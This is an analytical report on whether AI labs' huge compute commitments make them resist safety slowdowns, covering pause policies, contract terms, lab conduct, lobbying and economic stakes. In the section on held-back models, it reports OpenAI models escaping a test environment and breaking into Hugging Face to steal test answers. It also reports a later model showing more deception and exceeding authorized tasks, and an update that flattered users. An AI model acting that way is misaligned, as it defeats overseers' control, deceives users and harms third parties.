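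A second option would require each lab to use perhaps 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 percent for everything else, including training. The publishing requirement is meant to discourage labs from disguising other research as safety work, because rivals could use the results for free.

Applying those percentages to Anthropic's first half shows how much depends on demand. The last column assumes that idle compute doesn't count toward the percentages.

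| Billions of dollars of compute | Actual | Rule applies, and Anthropic finds enough customers | Rule applies, with no new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 2.4 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Published safety research | Included in the row below | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Other research and training | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Under the rule, Anthropic would still have to pay its full compute bill, and without new customers more than 60 percent of that compute would sit idle. Labs that already use most of their compute for customers would find the rule much easier to follow.

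The rule would also reward labs for selling inference at a loss, or even giving it away, if the extra training were valuable enough. A lab would need another $14 of compute serving customers for every extra $1 it wanted to use for training. Auditors would therefore have to check that the outside customers were genuine, as well as how the lab used its compute.

A safety slowdown could come at a difficult time for Anthropic. The AI Futures Project recommends aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Anthropic's payments peak in about the same years. If Anthropic used 70 percent of $117 billion of annual compute for customers, that would be about $82 billion a year, nearly eight times the rate in the third quarter of 2026, assuming it divided its compute that quarter as it did in the first half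 of the year.

A third option would bar labs from using an AI model for research until nine months after it finished training. This would affect existing commitments least because labs could keep training models and sell the newest ones immediately, although their research would slow.

The fourth option, which the AI Futures Project considers best in principle, is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each lab's work, and the government might require the chance of an existential catastrophe to stay below 1 percent a month. A lab could keep training as long as the assessors considered its work safe. But a lab ordering chips for 2029 couldn't know whether it would be allowed to train on them.

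Competition from China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Anthropic could probably pay for a year like that. Even at the higher payments that start in October 2027, a year of flat revenue would cost it about $67 billion in cash, just over a quarter of what it had after its November share sales. OpenAI would find it harder, because with flat revenue and its planned spending on compute, it would use more than half of its cash.

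The group also recommends a trial in which labs spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research. For Anthropic, that would have been $0.4 billion to $1.8 billion in the first half of the year, though it may already have been spending some of that on safety.

### Contracts that would make slowing down cheaper

Some existing contract terms would already help a lab slow down, although the companies agreed to them for other reasons.

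| Contract design | Effect in a slowdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Termination on 90 days' notice | Ends payments for compute the lab no longer needs, but lets the supplier leave too | In use in Anthropic's SpaceX contracts |
| Ordering chips after the building | Reduces idle chips and the overhang | In use in Anthropic Direct |
| Minimum payments from customers | Keeps revenue coming in when rivals release newer models | In use with some of Anthropic's business customers |
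| Later deliveries during a pause | Postpones payments and reduces the overhang | Proposal only |
| Change-of-law clause that names limits on training | Lets the lab reduce its order if a law stops it from training | Proposal only |
| Suspended rent during an independently certified pause | Saves cash without ending the contract | Proposal only |
| Equipment altered so it can only run inference | Lets the lab keep earning from its chips while others verify that it isn't training | Proposal only, from the AI Futures Project |

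A right to suspend rent need not be expensive. Suppose a lab owes $2 billion a year for five years and wants the right to stop paying for six months. The supplier would lose at most $1 billion, and less if it rented the chips to someone else. If the chance of a pause is 10 percent, a fee of $100 million, or 1 percent of the contract, would cover the supplier's expected loss.

Lenders may object, because many developers need the rent to repay their loans on fixed dates. The lab could set aside six months' rent or find a guarantor, though either would raise the price. The contract would also need an independent auditor or a government agency to decide when a pause qualified. Otherwise, a lab with too few customers could announce a safety pause to avoid paying rent.

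## Have heavily committed firms resisted slowing down?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the largest commitments for their size, both held models back in 2026 and asked the American government to help the industry slow down. Neither has promised to stop for long while its rivals continue, and OpenAI has also worked against laws that would require outside audits. Google, Meta and Microsoft have lobbied against state AI laws too, but they began before signing most of their contracts.

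A firm that resisted slowing down might oppose safety laws, weaken its own safety policy, release a model that had failed its tests, or refuse to slow down unless its rivals did. None of these would prove that its infrastructure commitments were the cause. A company with no debts could still oppose a badly written law, and one with a careless rival might have good reasons not to stop alone. Timing can help identify the cause, because it's hard to attribute a company's behavior to a contract if the behavior began before the company signed it.

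### Models the labs held back

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that a model called Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws, including some that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access so they could repair their software first. Within weeks, the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement.

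Withholding Mythos probably didn't cost Anthropic much. Its revenue more than doubled that quarter, and the company was short of compute, so a public launch would have competed for capacity with models it was already selling. Later versions of Mythos reached customers.

OpenAI had a stronger reason to stop. In July it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A later Axios article, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describes a pause in only parts of OpenAI's development of frontier models, the most capable kind.

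*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that threshold until it had better controls. It did not confirm that the threshold had been reached, and it released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after the disclosure. Within days, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

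OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI's revenue had stalled by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

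This is the best evidence that a lab with heavy commitments will accept a delay even when it needs sales. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses don't want to give their files and passwords to a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A harder test would be whether a lab delays a model that customers want and only its safety team distrusts.

OpenAI had been less careful before it signed its largest contracts. Employees told *The Washington Post* that it squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter its users, although some expert testers had said that something felt slightly off. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first released the model in March 2025. If commitments were the main cause of hasty releases,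 the haste should have come after the contracts. But the labs may have become more careful because their models became more dangerous, and commitments might still have made them less careful than they would otherwise have been.

### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

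The letter soon had 1,224 signers, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They included Pachocki, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the letter as companies. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and offered to help the government build the tools to do so. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

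| Company | Signers | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers come from LinkedIn and are approximate. Many of the signers at Anthropic presumably owned shares in the company, which was about to go public, so their request could have cost them a lot of money. But in the letter they asked only for preparation, and a pause that applied to every lab would cost Anthropic much less than one it took alone.

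Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. He objected to the opening claim that the outcome "is not guaranteed", because many experts think AI could well destroy civilization. Mowshowitz agreed this sentence was weak, but argued a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signers.

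### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic had set out its own position in June in *When AI builds itself*. It expected to join any pause that its leading rivals verifiably observed. An agreement would have to cover several well-funded labs in more than one country and define what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic acknowledged that a lab can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that past arms control systems took decades to build.

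In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within two days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

METR, which tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. This comparison with the previous year can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's essay.

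After reading the prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. He thought it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wait for the whole industry before taking any other step.

The prospectus passages that Lansing (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* are less direct. Anthropic told investors that it had advocated "industry-wide standards" so that AI capabilities don't advance faster than safety work. It warned that such rules would apply to Anthropic too and could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". These passages support slowing down under common rules but don't rule out slowing down alone.

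Anthropic's safety policy is closer to Mowshowitz's reading. It separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic writes of the stricter recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, because it expected future models to double the pace of progress. The company said it was still evaluating what this implied.

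Twenty days later, Anthropic did slow down alone, though only slightly. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It also promised not to use any new frontier model to improve future models for the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the most dangerous models are six generations away. Six 14-day waits would delay them by at most 12 weeks, and by less in practice, because Anthropic could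 keep doing research with its previous model during each wait.

The six-week delay is more substantial. Anthropic must still pay for the compute, and it can't be sure that OpenAI or Google will wait. So Mowshowitz was right that Anthropic would not accept a long slowdown alone, but it was willing to accept a short one.

### A pause proposal three days after a share filing

Anthropic published its pause proposal on 4 June 2026, three days after submitting a confidential draft of its prospectus. Buntz (2026) notes in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that the company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Critics saw the proposal as advertising. The State of Brand called the pledge "morally resonant, operationally inert, and excellent copy for a prospectus", pointing out that Anthropic had promised to stop only if its rivals verifiably did, and that the systems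 needed to verify this did not exist.

The criticism of the pledge is fair, since nothing in it limited Anthropic before the share sale. It is less clear that the proposal helped sell shares. Some investors may take a warning about AI's dangers as a boast about its power, but others would worry about a company that wants the right to stop making its product. Anthropic also told investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. Another article, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, rejects the charge of hypocrisy and treats the governance terms in the prospectus as a better guide to Anthropic's intentions.

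Anthropic announced the six-week delay at the end of November, when it already had the investors' money. This also counts against the advertising theory, because restraint meant only to sell shares should have ended once they were sold.

Anthropic defends its conditions mainly by arguing that pausing alone "accomplishes much less", because a rival would take the lead. Amodei has also argued that a careful company can raise standards across the industry, since rivals copy the practices that help it recruit, and that it can do this best when it is in the lead.

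This defense is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A lab that is three months ahead can stop for three months and be level with its rivals when it resumes, but a lab that is already level would fall behind. The defense also assumes that the rivals are less careful. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes in a footnote that a company can still pull others toward better practices when it is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

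### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Three of the companies have made parts of their safety policies depend on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

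Anthropic followed in February 2026, when it revised its policy to drop a commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors kept going.

All three changes appear to be responses to competition. OpenAI and Google made theirs before taking on most of their commitments, and Anthropic made its change before signing its largest contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Commitments may still make the old promises harder to restore, because a lab that again promised to stop training would have to explain to its lenders how it would pay for the idle compute.

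### Lobbying and campaign money

A company should be willing to pay for lobbying as long as

cost of lobbying < cost of the law × reduction in the chance that it passes.

If a law would leave a company with $10 billion of idle compute, spending $65 million to oppose it makes sense if doing so lowers the law's chance of passing by just 0.65 percentage points. Larger commitments make some laws more costly for companies, so they should also increase lobbying spending.

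The companies' positions only partly fit the idea that heavy commitments make firms resist slowing down. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI had few binding contracts that year, and the other companies' commitments were a fraction of what they became. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were asking the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years.

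Later, in July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

OpenAI's position is mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws, although he gave his own money rather than the company's. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and whom the group has targeted, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. During the same period, OpenAI was calling for a way to slow the whole industry.

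Anthropic has by far the largest commitments relative to its revenue of any company that has campaigned for regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic opposed the original version of SB 1047, and Lansing counts it among the bill's opponents, but after amendments Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025.

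However, Anthropic prefers laws it has helped write. In October 2026 *Politico* reported that the company was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. But it would also have overridden so many state laws that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing.

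### Five companies compared

The next table compares each company's commitments with its yearly revenue. For OpenAI and Anthropic, revenue is the annual rate in late 2026. For the others, it is 2025 revenue, which makes their ratios somewhat too high. OpenAI's commitments are the headline value of its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The low end of Microsoft's range counts only its leases. The high end is the most Microsoft could owe if all of the purchase commitments estimated earlier for Microsoft and Oracle were Microsoft's.

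| Company | Commitments | Multiple of yearly revenue | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $688 billion | 14 | Paused some training, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, backed the staff letter | Worked against mandatory audits, can relax its policy if a rival does |
| Anthropic | $901 billion | 13 | Withheld Mythos, delayed training by six weeks, backed the staff letter | Dropped its promise to stop alone |
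| Meta | $810 billion | 4 | Chief scientist signed the staff letter | Election spending, refused the EU code |
| Alphabet | $1,055 billion | 2.6 | Senior staff signed the staff letter, signed the EU code | Lobbied against state laws, late safety report |
| Microsoft | $330 billion to $600 billion | 1 to 2 | Signed the EU code | Lobbied against state laws |

Commitments measured in dollars match conduct poorly. Alphabet has the most and Microsoft probably the least, but their records look similar. Relative to revenue, the two most committed companies have shown the most restraint, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

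This doesn't mean that commitments make companies careful. If two of the five companies showed restraint for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one in ten chance that they were the two with the highest ratios. OpenAI and Anthropic also differ from the other three in more than their ratios. They began with a mission to make AI safe, have no older business to protect, and have had more dangerous models to hold back. A company that has never built a model like Mythos has had no chance to show whether it would withhold one.

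Political circumstances also differ. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court in 2026 over its refusal to allow the military all lawful uses of its models, including mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute may have made Anthropic more willing to criticize the government's approach to AI, or given it a reason to look cooperative.

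Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of these differences. Anthropic kept adding to its commitments through the autumn of 2026 and announced its first training delay at the end of that period. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before it signed its big contracts, and after signing them it endorsed a way to slow the industry. Neither became more hostile to slowing down as its commitments grew. But their models became more dangerous over the same months, which could have hidden any resistance the commitments caused.

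The labs' preference for a slowdown that covers everyone fits the commitments theory but does little to test it. A lab with a large compute bill can't afford to lose customers for long, so under the theory it should resist pausing alone but accept a joint pause. A lab with no commitments would also want to keep its customers, so it could have the same preference.

### What governments stand to lose

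The US economy also gains from companies building data centers. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that the construction had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or roughly $100 billion a year. Most of the money goes to imports, such as processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which don't count toward US output. Including the effect of the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

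The United States could absorb a loss of 0.3 percent of GDP, and most kinds of slowdown wouldn't cause it. If labs paused training but kept serving customers, builders could keep working on sites already under contract. Only a halt to new data centers would cause most of that loss, and some of the workers and materials would go into other construction.

A fall in share prices would worry officials more. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. If those shares fell by a quarter and nothing else changed, the whole market would drop by 10 percent. Voters would see the loss in their retirement savings, and the government would collect less tax on capital gains.

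Local governments have a narrower interest. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes on the buildings and the equipment inside them. The taxable value of servers falls as they age, so the county relies on companies to keep installing new ones.

The American government has given a different reason for refusing to slow down. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026. Concern about jobs or share prices could motivate such statements, but fear of China would be enough to explain them.

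The same government had already interrupted the labs' sales that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials were evidently willing to accept some economic cost when they thought a particular model was dangerous. But stopping one model for a few weeks is much easier than stopping an industry, and the government did not ask anyone to stop building.

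### Shareholders and lenders

Shareholders have not yet punished a lab for slowing down. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its training delay and waiting period. Other news may have moved the price, and investors may have thought the measures too small to matter, so a year-long delay would be a better test.

Anthropic's outside shareholders also have little power to prevent a slowdown, because they control neither the board nor most of the votes. OpenAI still has to raise money from investors, so it may have to give their wishes more weight. Haste could also hurt shareholders. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

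Lenders should care less than shareholders about which lab is ahead, because they earn fixed interest. A training pause does them little harm if customers keep paying, and it could help them if it prevented an accident that would have bankrupted the borrower. They would object to a pause long enough to drive customers away.

Lenders and landlords have the strongest reason to oppose a halt to construction. If a law stopped work on a half-built data center, the developer would still have to repay its loan, while the tenant might owe no rent. Lawmakers could exempt projects already under way, but $1.3 trillion of leases had not yet started in October 2026, so the exemption would allow years of further building.
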